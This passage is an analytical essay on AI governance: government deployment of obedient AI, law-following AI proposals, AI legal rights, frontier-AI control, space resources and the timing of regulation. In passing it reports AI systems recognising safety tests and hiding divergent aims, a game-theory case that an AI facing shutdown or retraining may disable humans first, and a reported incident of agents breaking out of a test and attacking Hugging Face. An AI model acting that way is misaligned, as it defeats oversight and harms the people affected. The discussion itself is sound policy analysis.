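Officials who object to an order can also tell the press. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) point out that the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib came to light because soldiers and employees spoke up. An AI system designed for government work would keep secrets by default. It would not fear prosecution under a later president, and it could finish a task before a court had time to stop it.

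Congress has not decided what government AI systems must refuse to do. Until it does, agencies and AI companies will settle the matter in contracts. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar Pentagon contractors from doing business with it. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, so courts can still intervene, at least when a company is willing to sue. Goodwin and Salem (2026) object in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that policymaking by contract gives the public no say.

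This default could last because restricting AI in government is harder than deploying it. A president can usually buy AI with money that Congress has already granted. Congress would probably have to override a veto to forbid a use, and Rozenshtein finds it very hard to imagine a large enough majority. Agencies may also lose the staff who know how to do the work without AI. A later president who wanted to restore human judgement would then have to hire and train people first.

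Bureaucratic resistance is not always a safeguard, though. Officials can obstruct a lawful policy that voters chose, and soldiers and police have carried out many unlawful orders. Rozenshtein himself thinks AI could make government faster and less biased. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect the government to keep adopting AI more slowly than private companies, which leaves some time to prepare.

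These are good reasons to allow some AI in government, but they do not remove the worry about unlawful orders, because a coup can fail if even a minority of officials refuse to take part.

### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

Winter helped to write the main proposal for restoring the possibility of refusal, *Law-Following AI* (2025). In it, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes roles should refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when their users order them to. They define an AI agent as a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, though they accept that a statute would need a less demanding definition. They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get their users into trouble.

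Existing law relies on punishing people, and this works badly when the wrongdoer is software. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. Suppose instead that an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing. The statute applies only to a "person", so it does not cover the AI. The medical staff are not liable, because the AI deceived them. If the state is immune from lawsuits under its own law, the prisoner cannot recover damages from anyone.

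Legislators could place the duty on whoever develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent. For government agents, O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that lawsuits after the fact would be enough. They would require an agent to reach a minimum score on tests of legal compliance before taking a sensitive government job, much as people with serious criminal convictions usually cannot join the FBI or the armed forces. Courts could also set aside decisions made by a henchman. O'Keefe and colleagues are less sure which requirements should apply to private companies.

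A lot depends on whose reading of the law an AI agent follows. The president can issue legal interpretations, usually through Justice Department lawyers, that bind the executive branch. If those interpretations also bound AI agents, a president with compliant lawyers could make almost any order count as legal. But an agent that relied on its own reading might reach conclusions that no court would accept.

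O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, ignoring the possibility of bribed judges or a presidential pardon. But many questions about presidential power never reach a court. One trial judge's ruling could also change how every government AI agent in the country behaves. To reduce that risk, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest assigning such disputes to a panel of randomly chosen judges.

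*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems sometimes recognise a safety test and sometimes conceal that their aims differ from those their developers intended. A minimum score on these tests would then show only that an agent can follow the law, not that it will.

Finally, an agent that follows the law would follow bad laws too, so in a dictatorship it would help the dictator. Kolt and colleagues base their case on rules made by legitimate institutions in democratic societies. They also treat legal compliance as a minimum, and say developers should add other standards to it.

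### Loopholes and congressional approval

Even in a democracy, an AI agent that broke no law could do great harm, because laws have gaps. O'Keefe (2026) accepts this as a limit on his earlier proposal in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. He imagines a system that combines records agencies already hold with purchased data and public camera footage, then looks for crimes and recommends prosecutions. It would probably find thousands of crimes, and a government could prosecute its political opponents while ignoring crimes by its allies. Each prosecution might be lawful by itself, and defendants find it very hard to prove that prosecutors singled them out.

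Because no one in Congress can foresee every such use, O'Keefe would have Congress list certain protected uses, such as prosecutions, criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country, and forbid AI in them unless a statute allowed it. Testing and some classes of lower-risk systems would be exempt.

A president who wanted to deploy a system would send Congress a description of it, the test results, and a list of permitted users and purposes. Members could ask how the system behaves in ambiguous situations, much as senators examine a nominee's character. Congress would then pass an ordinary bill approving that system alone, perhaps with an expiry date. Officials and suppliers who deliberately broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

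At present, if Congress is divided, the president can deploy the system. Under O'Keefe's rule, the system would stay switched off until the president won a majority in both chambers, and usually 60 votes in the Senate.

Congress may be too gridlocked, and know too little about AI, to do this job. O'Keefe would give it an office of AI experts with separate staff for each party, but that would help more with the lack of knowledge than with the gridlock, so some useful systems would probably go unapproved for years. A president could also veto the proposal itself. It might have a better chance if it took effect only after the next presidential inauguration, because neither party would know whose president it would restrain.

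### Legal duties and rights for AI systems

The law does not currently treat AI systems as legal actors, so they cannot own property, make contracts on their own behalf or owe damages. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks that practice will move ahead of this doctrine. He describes a start-up whose founder hands the work to a team of AI agents. One agent collects data from websites, possibly in breach of the sites' terms. Another writes a pitch to investors that might amount to fraud. The agents are subject to law in practice, because what they do either complies with it or doesn't. They also use law when they buy data under a contract, and may one day try to sue a supplier who fails to deliver.

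AI systems are also starting to make law. They can draft statutes, interpret contracts and write something close to a judicial opinion. Kolt sees this as a problem for anyone who hopes law will keep AI under control, because AI agents will help shape the rules that govern them. He also worries that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle. If thousands of judges and officials consulted the same few models, for example, one odd interpretation could affect many of their decisions at once.

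Designers can use law to guide AI without changing its legal status. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a system could obey the rules that would apply to a person in its place, or use lawyers' methods of interpretation when its instructions do not cover a case. It could also follow the model of legal relationships such as agency, in which an employee must sometimes ask the employer before acting.

O'Keefe and colleagues go further, proposing that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them the full rights of legal persons. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) critically evaluates their proposal and looks to Spanish law for a comparable arrangement.

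In their 2024 article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. Their main aim is to protect humans. If an AI has goals that people dislike, people will want to switch it off or retrain it, which gives the AI a reason to disable them first.

An invented example shows how rights might help. If people and the AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3 units. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 instead of 3. Now suppose trade would give each side an income worth another 9 units if peace lasts. Peace is then worth 12, and attacking a peaceful partner is worth only 5. Neither side will invest in that trade unless the law enforces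 contracts and protects property. This is why Salib and Goldstein think that merely forbidding cruelty to AI would do little for human safety.

Trade makes peace possible in this example but does not guarantee it. A side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. The argument also weakens as AI becomes more capable. If the AI can soon do everything for itself and its trade with people is worth only 1 unit, peace is worth 4 to it, and it again does better by attacking.

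Rights would also let AI systems accumulate wealth. An AI that worked day and night and copied itself could come to own much of the economy, and could spend the money on lobbying without using force. People could also use AI legal persons to escape liability, as Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017. A company might assign a dangerous activity to an AI with few assets, leaving the victims with nobody worth suing. Courts would also need a way to decide which of a thousand identical copies had signed a contract.

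If legislatures do nothing, AI systems will have no formal rights, but company law may offer a way around this. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, use its operating agreement to put an AI system in charge, and then withdraw. The AI would then control a company that can own property and sue. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

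Taking rights back from AI systems would be difficult once other people depended on those rights. Banks, suppliers and insurers with AI customers would lose money, and AI systems could pay for their own lawyers. Courts might also add protection that legislators had not intended, as they did for corporations. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court held that a corporate charter was a contract, which New Hampshire could not rewrite without the college's consent. States responded by reserving the power to amend the charters they granted, and a law on AI rights could reserve a similar power.

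In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws should lapse after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless legislators renew them. He gives AI rights as an example of a subject people do not yet know enough about to make a lasting decision. An expiry date helps only if people are still free to reconsider the law when it expires, and by then AI systems might be rich enough to influence the vote.

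### Who may build the most capable systems

No treaty limits which countries or companies may build the most capable AI, or requires them to share what they gain from it. If governments leave it that way, whoever builds superintelligence first will largely set the terms. (Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all intellectual work.)

MacAskill thinks the builder of a powerful AI system might become something like a world government without planning to. The builder has to decide whom the system obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the system's labour then makes up more than 99% of the economy, the board's decisions could matter more than those of any legislature. Whether to give that power away would also be the board's decision.

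MacAskill would rather see a group of democratic allies build it, or a single country that divided control among several companies and branches of government. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, shows how governments might begin. Its member governments started with interim agreements, opened talks on permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. He says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Among these countries, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan also have bargaining power over AI, because they supply parts of the chip industry that would take years to replace.

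A country that expects to win the race may see little reason to share. MacAskill replies that a guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain is better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. The average share is the same, so this appeals only to leaders who dislike large risks, as most probably do. He adds that people already in power have reason to fear an economy that doubles every six months.

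Governments would still have to check that the others were keeping an agreement, and few would welcome inspectors in their military data centres. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper on LawAI's website, builds on the idea of law-following AI by proposing that states use AI agents that carry out instructions unless the goals or actions involved would breach a designated treaty. If the United States and China agreed not to attack each other's power grids, for example, each country's agents would refuse an officer's order to attack the other's grid. As with MacAskill's AI-enforced treaties, each government would have to verify the other's systems, including any agents kept in reserve, and that might require inspections almost as intrusive as the ones the proposal is meant to avoid.

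The United States and China have taken a much smaller first step. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November.

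Talks and an incident channel fall far short of limiting what either country may build, but they could last. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and later governments kept it.

A binding treaty may take too long to negotiate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to work on superintelligence, has drafted one. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the START treaty of 1991, which reduced American and Soviet nuclear weapons, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Nine years of talks starting now would end in 2035, about five years after Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts.

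### Claims to resources in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim the Moon or any other celestial body as territory, and makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. It does not settle whether a company owns the material it extracts. A 2015 United States law lets US citizens own and sell what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. More than 50 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles from 2020 under which extraction does not automatically break the 1967 treaty. The Moon Agreement of 1979 called for an international system to manage these resources, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

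If governments make no further decisions, new resources will mostly go to whoever reaches them first. MacAskill fears that this could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all the others without fighting a war.

A head start in claiming resources in space matters more when growth is faster. If two countries can each double the resources they control every year, and one starts three years before the other, it will keep eight times as much as its rival and end up with about 89% of the total when nothing is left to claim. If doubling takes four years, the same head start gives it only about 63%. A rule that reserved half of the resources for each country would cancel the advantage in both cases.

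MacAskill would prefer to postpone large claims in space. For instance, limits could begin to apply when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. He also suggests adding a clause to new space laws and treaties making travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything found there, conditional on international agreement. He thinks such a clause might meet little opposition today because hardly anyone has an interest at stake. Supporters could propose it to a United Nations working group that is due to recommend principles on space resources in 2027.

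The clause probably would not restrain anyone when it mattered. Any party can leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice, and a country powerful enough to take over the solar system could probably ignore other countries' protests. MacAskill acknowledges that the governments concerned do not take these proposals seriously, presumably because they think very rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years is extremely unlikely. If they are right, later legislators will have plenty of time to write better rules.

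### Timing and speculation compared

The four subjects differ considerably in how soon decisions are needed and in how much has to happen before those decisions could have lasting effects.

| Subject | When a decision falls due | What happens if nobody decides | What the lasting effect depends on | How speculative that is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government use of AI | Now, since agencies are already signing contracts | Presidents and suppliers settle the terms | Obedient AI systems replace many officials | Least, because much of the technology exists |
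| Legal status of AI systems | When AI agents do much business on their own, perhaps within a few years | AI has no formal rights, but may gain some through company law | AI systems hold enough wealth to defend their rights | Fairly |
| Control of the most capable systems | Before one project gets far ahead, which could be by 2030 or decades later | The first builder sets the terms | Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive lead | Very |
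| Space resources | 2027 for the UN principles, probably much later for large claims | The first to arrive takes most | Industry in space grows extremely fast, and strong countries obey the rules | Most |

Government use of AI ranks first on both measures. Its effects do not depend on superintelligence, and each deployment makes the existing default harder to change. Control of the most capable systems has higher stakes, but no single legislature can settle it, and the argument that its effects would last depends on a forecast that many experts reject.

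Waiting to grant AI rights preserves more options than granting them early, because a legislature can grant rights later more easily than it can revoke them. But if AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, they could be harmed during the delay. The case for acting soon is weakest for space law, although adding one clause to a treaty that diplomats are already negotiating would take very little effort.

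## When governments should decide

If decisions about AI last for decades, a legislature that acts on a false alarm could hold back useful technology long after the mistake is clear. But if it waits for proof, the harm may already have happened, or the companies responsible may have become too powerful to regulate.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them while they can still change the technology, which is rarely the case. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

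According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, the second half of the dilemma arises because people and institutions adapt to a technology, and those who benefit from it obstruct later controls. Pierson described much the same process for laws. A government can therefore get stuck with a bad rule for the same reasons it can get stuck with a bad technology.

Laws also tend to change more slowly than technology, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Technology Liberation Front treats Collingridge's dilemma as more or less a restatement of this problem, but the two can differ. Faster lawmaking helps when people can already see the harm, but it doesn't reveal effects that nobody has discovered. Companies began selling chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators in the 1930s, but chemists didn't discover the threat to the ozone layer until 1974, so even a very fast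 legislature could not have acted on it in 1935.

AI has both problems. Winter and Bullock point out that a model may have abilities its developers don't know about at first. They add that institutions are bad at responding to exponential growth. The International Energy Agency, for example, spent more than a decade predicting that growth in solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year.

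Collingridge advised favoring decisions that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake. Economists have worked out the value of being able to correct a decision later.

### What waiting is worth

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced the idea to environmental economics in 1974. Fisher explains it in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) with a choice between preserving and developing a piece of land over two periods.

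Suppose a government can dam a valley now or in ten years. After those ten years, the dam will be worth 60. The wild valley will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and by then the government will know which. On average the valley is worth 50, so the dam looks better. But a government that waits can build the dam if the valley turns out to be worth nothing and preserve the valley if it turns out to be worth 100. It gets either 60 or 100, an average of 80. In symbols, with E for the average over the possible futures:

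option value = E[max(dam, valley)] − max(E[dam], E[valley]) = 80 − 60 = 20

The government should therefore build now only if having the dam for the first ten years is worth at least 20 more than having the valley. Option value is never negative, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, left option value out by using the averages.

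Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later analysed companies that must decide whether to build a factory before they know what its product will sell for. They likened the chance to invest later to a call option, which gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Fisher shows that their measure of option value is the same as the one from environmental economics. In both cases, waiting is valuable only if the decision-maker will learn something and will still be free to act on it. A government therefore gains little by waiting on AI unless it studies AI in the meantime and can still pass a law afterwards.

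### Costs and harms that nobody can undo

Waiting looks safe in the valley example because only building the dam is irreversible. With regulation, both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes how these effects are reasons for opposite choices. If a law makes power companies install equipment to clean their smoke, repealing it doesn't give them their money back, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time and some ecosystems never recover, which is a reason to act even when acting fails an ordinary cost-benefit test.

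Under an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, a government should adopt a policy once the damage it would prevent is worth as much as the policy costs. In Pindyck's simplest model, uncertainty about future damage raises that threshold by a factor of γ/(γ − 1), where γ depends on the discount rate and on how much estimates of the damage fluctuate. If the discount rate is 4% and the estimates have no trend but their yearly changes have a standard deviation of 20%, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the damage is worth twice the policy's cost. With a standard deviation of 10%, the threshold is about 1.4 times the cost.

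In the model, the government can never reverse the policy or recover its cost. The more easily a government can repeal a mistake, the less reason it has to set such a high threshold. Evidence that laws last is therefore also a reason to be cautious about passing them.

The economist Charles Sims writes in a seminar abstract that the irreversible cost of a policy often matters more than irreversible environmental damage. That would favour waiting to adopt a policy. But the usual result for pollution may not apply to AI, because AI's worst damage might come from a single irreversible event. Sims re-examines that result for a case with a tipping point.

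### A worked case

Suppose, using invented numbers, that advanced AI is dangerous with probability 0.3. If it is dangerous and no rule is in place, it causes 100 units of harm. A strict rule prevents all of that harm, but if AI turns out to be safe, the rule causes 20 units of harm through lost innovation.

- **Pass the strict rule now.** The rule is unneeded with probability 0.7, so the expected cost is 0.7 × 20 = 14.
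- **Do nothing.** The expected cost is 0.3 × 100 = 30.
- **Build capacity and decide later.** The government spends 2 on experts, tests and reporting. It learns whether AI is dangerous, and passes the strict rule only if it is. If AI is dangerous, there is a chance q that the harm comes before the rule does. The expected cost is 2 + 0.3 × q × 100 = 2 + 30q.

Building capacity is better than acting now if q is below 0.4, because 2 + 30q is then less than 14. If q is 0.2, for example, the loss from building capacity is 8, compared with 14 from acting now.

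That comparison assumes an unneeded rule is never repealed. If the legislature would repeal it half the time before it did any harm, the expected loss from acting now would be only 7, and waiting would be better only if q were below about 0.17. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for governments that are worse at repealing their mistakes.

Other assumptions matter as much:

| Change to the case | Cost of the strict rule now | Cost of building capacity and deciding later | Waiting is better if q is below |
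|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 2 + 30q | 0.40 |
| An unneeded rule goes half the time before it does harm | 7 | 2 + 30q | 0.17 |
| A late rule costs 10 even if AI is dangerous, because companies must rebuild their products | 14 | 5 + 27q | 0.33 |
| The legislature ignores 30% of clear warnings | 14 | 11 + 21q | 0.14 |
| The rule prevents only half the harm | 29 | 17 + 15q | 0.80 |
| The harm would cost 1,000 | 14 | 2 + 300q | 0.04 |
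| AI is dangerous with probability 0.5 | 10 | 2 + 50q | 0.16 |

The third row adds the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, which makes only a modest difference with these numbers. A legislature that doesn't respond to warnings is a bigger problem. Waiting is also much more attractive if the strict rule wouldn't work well, which is likely when legislators write it before they understand the risk.

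People who disagree about when to regulate AI often disagree about these numbers.

### Binding precaution

The case for strict rules now is strongest if the harm could be enormous and permanent. If the harm would cost 1,000 instead of 100, waiting makes sense only when the chance of harm before the government acts is below 4%. It is hard to be that confident about a technology its developers don't fully understand. A licensing law would also meet less resistance now than after many more businesses depend on unlicensed AI.

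Winter and Bullock distinguish several versions of the precautionary principle. The strictest version bans an activity until somebody proves it safe, which would rule out almost any revolutionary technology. The European Union's version also considers the costs of regulation, and Winter and Bullock think it may be compatible with their own view. A third version holds that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss, such as human extinction, outweighs any finite benefit.

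Winter and Bullock reply to the third version that the benefits may be just as infinite, since AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic that would otherwise destroy humanity. This is a good argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a delay. A ten-year delay would deprive humanity of ten years of AI's benefits, including its protection against other disasters, whereas extinction would deprive it of all of them. Their better point is that a delay in democracies might let authoritarian states get ahead. That is why groups such as MIRI want an international halt.

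Winter and Bullock also rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. However, if a technology had ended humanity, no one would be here to record it, so the historical record provides little evidence about such risks.

Under another approach, anticipatory governance, regulators predict how a technology will develop and write rules in advance. Winter and Bullock object that governments have been terrible at such predictions, as the Audio Home Recording Act showed. Regulators may lack the expertise to enforce what legislators have written, a further weakness of European precaution that Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discuss in the podcast episode *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*.

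### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, thinks people should generally be free to develop AI without asking permission. He wants governments to enforce existing laws and help companies agree on voluntary standards.

Laws against fraud, negligence and discrimination already apply to people who use AI. The harms of regulation are also hard to see, because nobody can identify the medicines that companies would have invented without it. Winter and Bullock, who don't share Thierer's conclusion, present nuclear power as the best example for his side. They write that excessive regulation kept it expensive and that hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution as a result. Slow growth in demand and cheap coal also held back American reactors, so regulation was only partly responsible. Such mistakes do more harm when laws last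 for decades, so the evidence on how long laws last also supports Thierer.

Winter and Bullock answer that almost nobody would apply this policy to nuclear weapons. If AI becomes about as useful to armies as nuclear weapons, governments will regulate it even if libertarians object. They conclude that Thierer's position tacitly depends on doubting that AI will become that powerful.

In the worked case, if q is 0.2, spending 2 on capacity is better than doing nothing whenever the probability of danger is above 2.5%. Someone can reasonably believe that the probability is lower, but many people who expect AI to develop gradually don't think it is that low. Even "AI as Normal Technology" calls for governments to build up expertise.

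### Private governance

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has proposed that private organisations do much of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have a similar proposal. The government would license private regulators, which would compete for AI companies as customers. It could withdraw the licence of any regulator that did its job badly.

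The main advantage of private regulators is speed. A private regulator could rewrite a testing standard in weeks, hire engineers at market salaries and use AI in its own work. If one regulator adopted a bad rule, the others wouldn't have to follow it, so the whole country would be less likely to get stuck with it. Private regulation therefore addresses both the pacing problem and the persistence of bad laws.

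Companies may choose lenient private regulators, and only a well-informed government office could tell a lenient regulator from an efficient one. Winter and Bullock therefore argue that private governance also requires the capacity they want governments to build. They add that a voluntary group cannot force a reckless company to comply when billions of dollars are at stake. Licensed regulators would also form an industry with an interest in keeping the system, which could make it hard to replace even if its standards were easy to change.

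Ball wants governments to wait for evidence before making new public law. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he explains that he opposed SB 1047 because models at the time could not reason well enough to make catastrophic risks likely soon. He said publicly that he would change his mind if they learned to check their own work and correct mistakes. OpenAI then released o1, its first reasoning model. After experimenting with it for a few weeks, Ball decided it met his test, and a year later he supported SB 53.

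One of Ball's readers objects that waiting can also lock in a path. Ball himself expects the politics of AI to become coarser and more populist, so by the time experts know which law to pass, it may be harder to pass. In the worked example, this would mean a higher chance that the legislature ignores a clear warning.

### The assumptions of radical optionality

Winter and Bullock call their own strategy radical optionality. Governments should avoid heavy regulation for now, but spend heavily on becoming able to regulate well. The argument rests on four assumptions:

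1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows in any detail what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity to oversee it takes years, so governments cannot wait until it arrives.

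The first assumption requires only a possibility, and Bullock (2026) relaxes it further in a shorter article, to "some possibility" within about 15 years. The second distinguishes their view from binding precaution, since someone already confident that AI was dangerous would have much less to learn by waiting. The third doesn't need the word "inevitably", because a government should prepare even if oversight is only likely to be necessary. The fourth is plausible for hiring and secure testing, which officials cannot improvise in a crisis.

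The strategy also needs a fifth assumption, that a government able to regulate will do so in time. A large staff of experts is of little use if Congress ignores them. In the worked case, if the legislature ignores 30% of clear warnings, the point at which waiting stops being worthwhile falls from 0.4 to about 0.14.

### What governments would do

Most of the measures would help governments learn. Companies would publish some information about their models and send more sensitive details privately to a federal agency. The Biden administration proposed such a reporting rule. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months, and the companies raised no basic objection. The proposal lapsed after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

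Independent auditors would later check whether each company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company was following it. Employees could report serious dangers to the government without losing their jobs, even if nobody had broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley has introduced a bill with this protection, and railway workers already have a similar one. Congress would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation permanent by law and give it more money to test models.

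Other measures would help governments act:

- **Hiring.** Agencies would recruit more AI experts than they currently need and keep a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times as much money as its American counterpart receives.
- **Security.** The US government would publish detailed standards for protecting AI companies from theft, and could make them a condition of federal contracts. If a foreign government can steal a model, domestic law no longer controls how people use it.
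- **Sharing information.** Agencies would agree in advance on how to exchange secret findings with each other and with allies. Governments would also assure companies that sharing safety information does not break competition law.

These measures would impose few costs on companies if legislators designed them well. Even if AI turned out to be harmless, the main loss would be public money.

"Radical" refers to how much money that would be. Winter and Bullock go too far when they say governments should spend almost without limit on anything that might help. They think even a 5% chance of improving a change as large as the industrial revolution would justify the cost. In the worked case, capacity is worth at most 14 − 30q. If q is 0.2, that limit is 8 units, four times the price assumed there. Legislators' time is also much scarcer than money, and the time Congress spends on hiring rules can't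 go to audits.

Winter and Bullock add that supporters of stricter rules should back these measures anyway, because a ban on frontier AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Their argument is persuasive if weaker laws lead to stricter ones. But a weak law can let politicians say they have dealt with the problem, as the early warning labels on cigarettes did.

### Objections to radical optionality

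Libertarians worry that governments with the means to intervene will do so when they don't need to. Winter and Bullock admit they can't rule this out, but point out that most of their measures give officials information and staff rather than the power to forbid anything. They also expect elected politicians to supervise the regulators.

The hammer objection matters more when AI is less likely to be dangerous. Suppose that the new capacity leads officials to impose an unneeded strict rule one time in five, and that q is 0.2. If AI is dangerous with probability 0.3, building capacity has an expected loss of about 10.8, which is still lower than the expected loss from acting now or doing nothing. If the probability is only 0.05, the expected loss is about 6.8 from building capacity and 5 from doing nothing. The objection therefore gives people who already doubt the danger a good reason to reject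 the strategy, but it shouldn't persuade many others.

Another objection is that flexible powers weaken democracy. An agency can update a rule faster than Congress can, partly because fewer people get a say. Winter and Bullock acknowledge the trade-off but reply that an unprepared government is more likely to do something drastic and undemocratic in an emergency, such as taking over AI development in secret.

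The most serious objection is that a government might use its new capacity to entrench itself. For this reason, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals and suggest that governments use only law-following AI. They think governments can improve their ability to protect people without increasing their ability to threaten them as much. For example, a skilled team of safety testers would be of little use to a would-be dictator.

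That is true of testing, but less so of a large body of secret information about AI companies. A reader of Bullock's article sees a related problem in the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader thinks this will make it very hard to build an expert staff that can test ideas freely. If regulators lose their jobs for giving unwelcome advice, more funding will not help them learn much.

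### Whether the 2026 incidents strengthen the case for acting now

Winter and Bullock's essay (April 2026) and Bullock's article (6 July) came out before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face later in July. The attack is relevant to the worked case in several ways.

The attack gives some reason to think q is higher than people had assumed, because it came from a model that OpenAI had not released. A government that plans to examine models just before release could be too late. But the damage was far short of a catastrophe, and people learned a great deal from it. If smaller accidents usually come before large ones, governments will get warnings in time to respond, which would make q lower.

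The effect on the probability of danger is clearer. Hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for, which is more likely if advanced AI is hard to control. Suppose the incident raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.5 and leaves q at 0.2. The expected loss from passing the strict rule falls to 10, because the rule is less likely to be unneeded. The expected loss from building capacity is 2 + 50 × 0.2 = 12, so acting now becomes the better choice.

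The incident also tested whether warnings lead to laws. By December, Congress had still not passed a binding law for frontier developers. Five months is a short time for Congress to pass a law, but AI may change a lot in that time.

The incident strengthens the case for some binding rules more than for others. Governments now know much of what they were waiting to learn about agents that break out of a test, so they would gain little by postponing rules on containing and monitoring them. They learned much less from the incident about other risks, such as whether AI will help terrorists make biological weapons.

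Governments could also lower q by slowing the technology down. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, suggests mandatory safety tests for any AI that companies use to develop more AI, or international limits on how many chips or power stations each country builds in a year. These limits would be easier to enforce than rules about software, because other countries can see construction. He expects rival governments to cheat if they think they can get ahead before anyone notices. But he thinks good spying would make it difficult to cheat secretly, and that leaders on both sides would prefer to avoid a very rapid upheaval.

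### Sunset clauses

If strict rules were easier to remove, governments would risk less by passing them earlier. One way to make a law easier to remove is a sunset clause, which ends the law unless legislators renew it. Freitas-Groff thinks most laws stay in place because of inattention, but inattention would cause a law with a sunset clause to lapse.

A sunset clause can remove good laws as well as bad ones. Suppose it removes an unneeded strict rule half the time before the rule does any harm, which reduces the expected harm from acting now from 14 to 7. Suppose it also removes a needed rule one time in ten, and that harm follows. This adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3, for a total of 10. That is still less than 14, so the clause is worth having unless legislators let needed rules lapse more than about 23% of the time.

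Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Some laws do expire. In 1994, the US Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 ended on schedule two years later.

Some temporary laws become permanent. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 had 16 surveillance provisions that were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, until they lapsed in 2020 because politicians could not agree. Congress also made the temporary ban on taxing internet access permanent, and in 2025 it did so for most of the temporary income tax cuts of 2017.

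Legislators may also renew a law without making the updates that a sunset clause is meant to prompt. In 1965 Congress required some states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. The requirement was to last five years, but Congress renewed it four times. The 2006 renewal passed the Senate by 98 votes to 0, but it kept the old formula for choosing states and counties, which was based on data from 1972 and earlier. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck the formula down because it was out of date.

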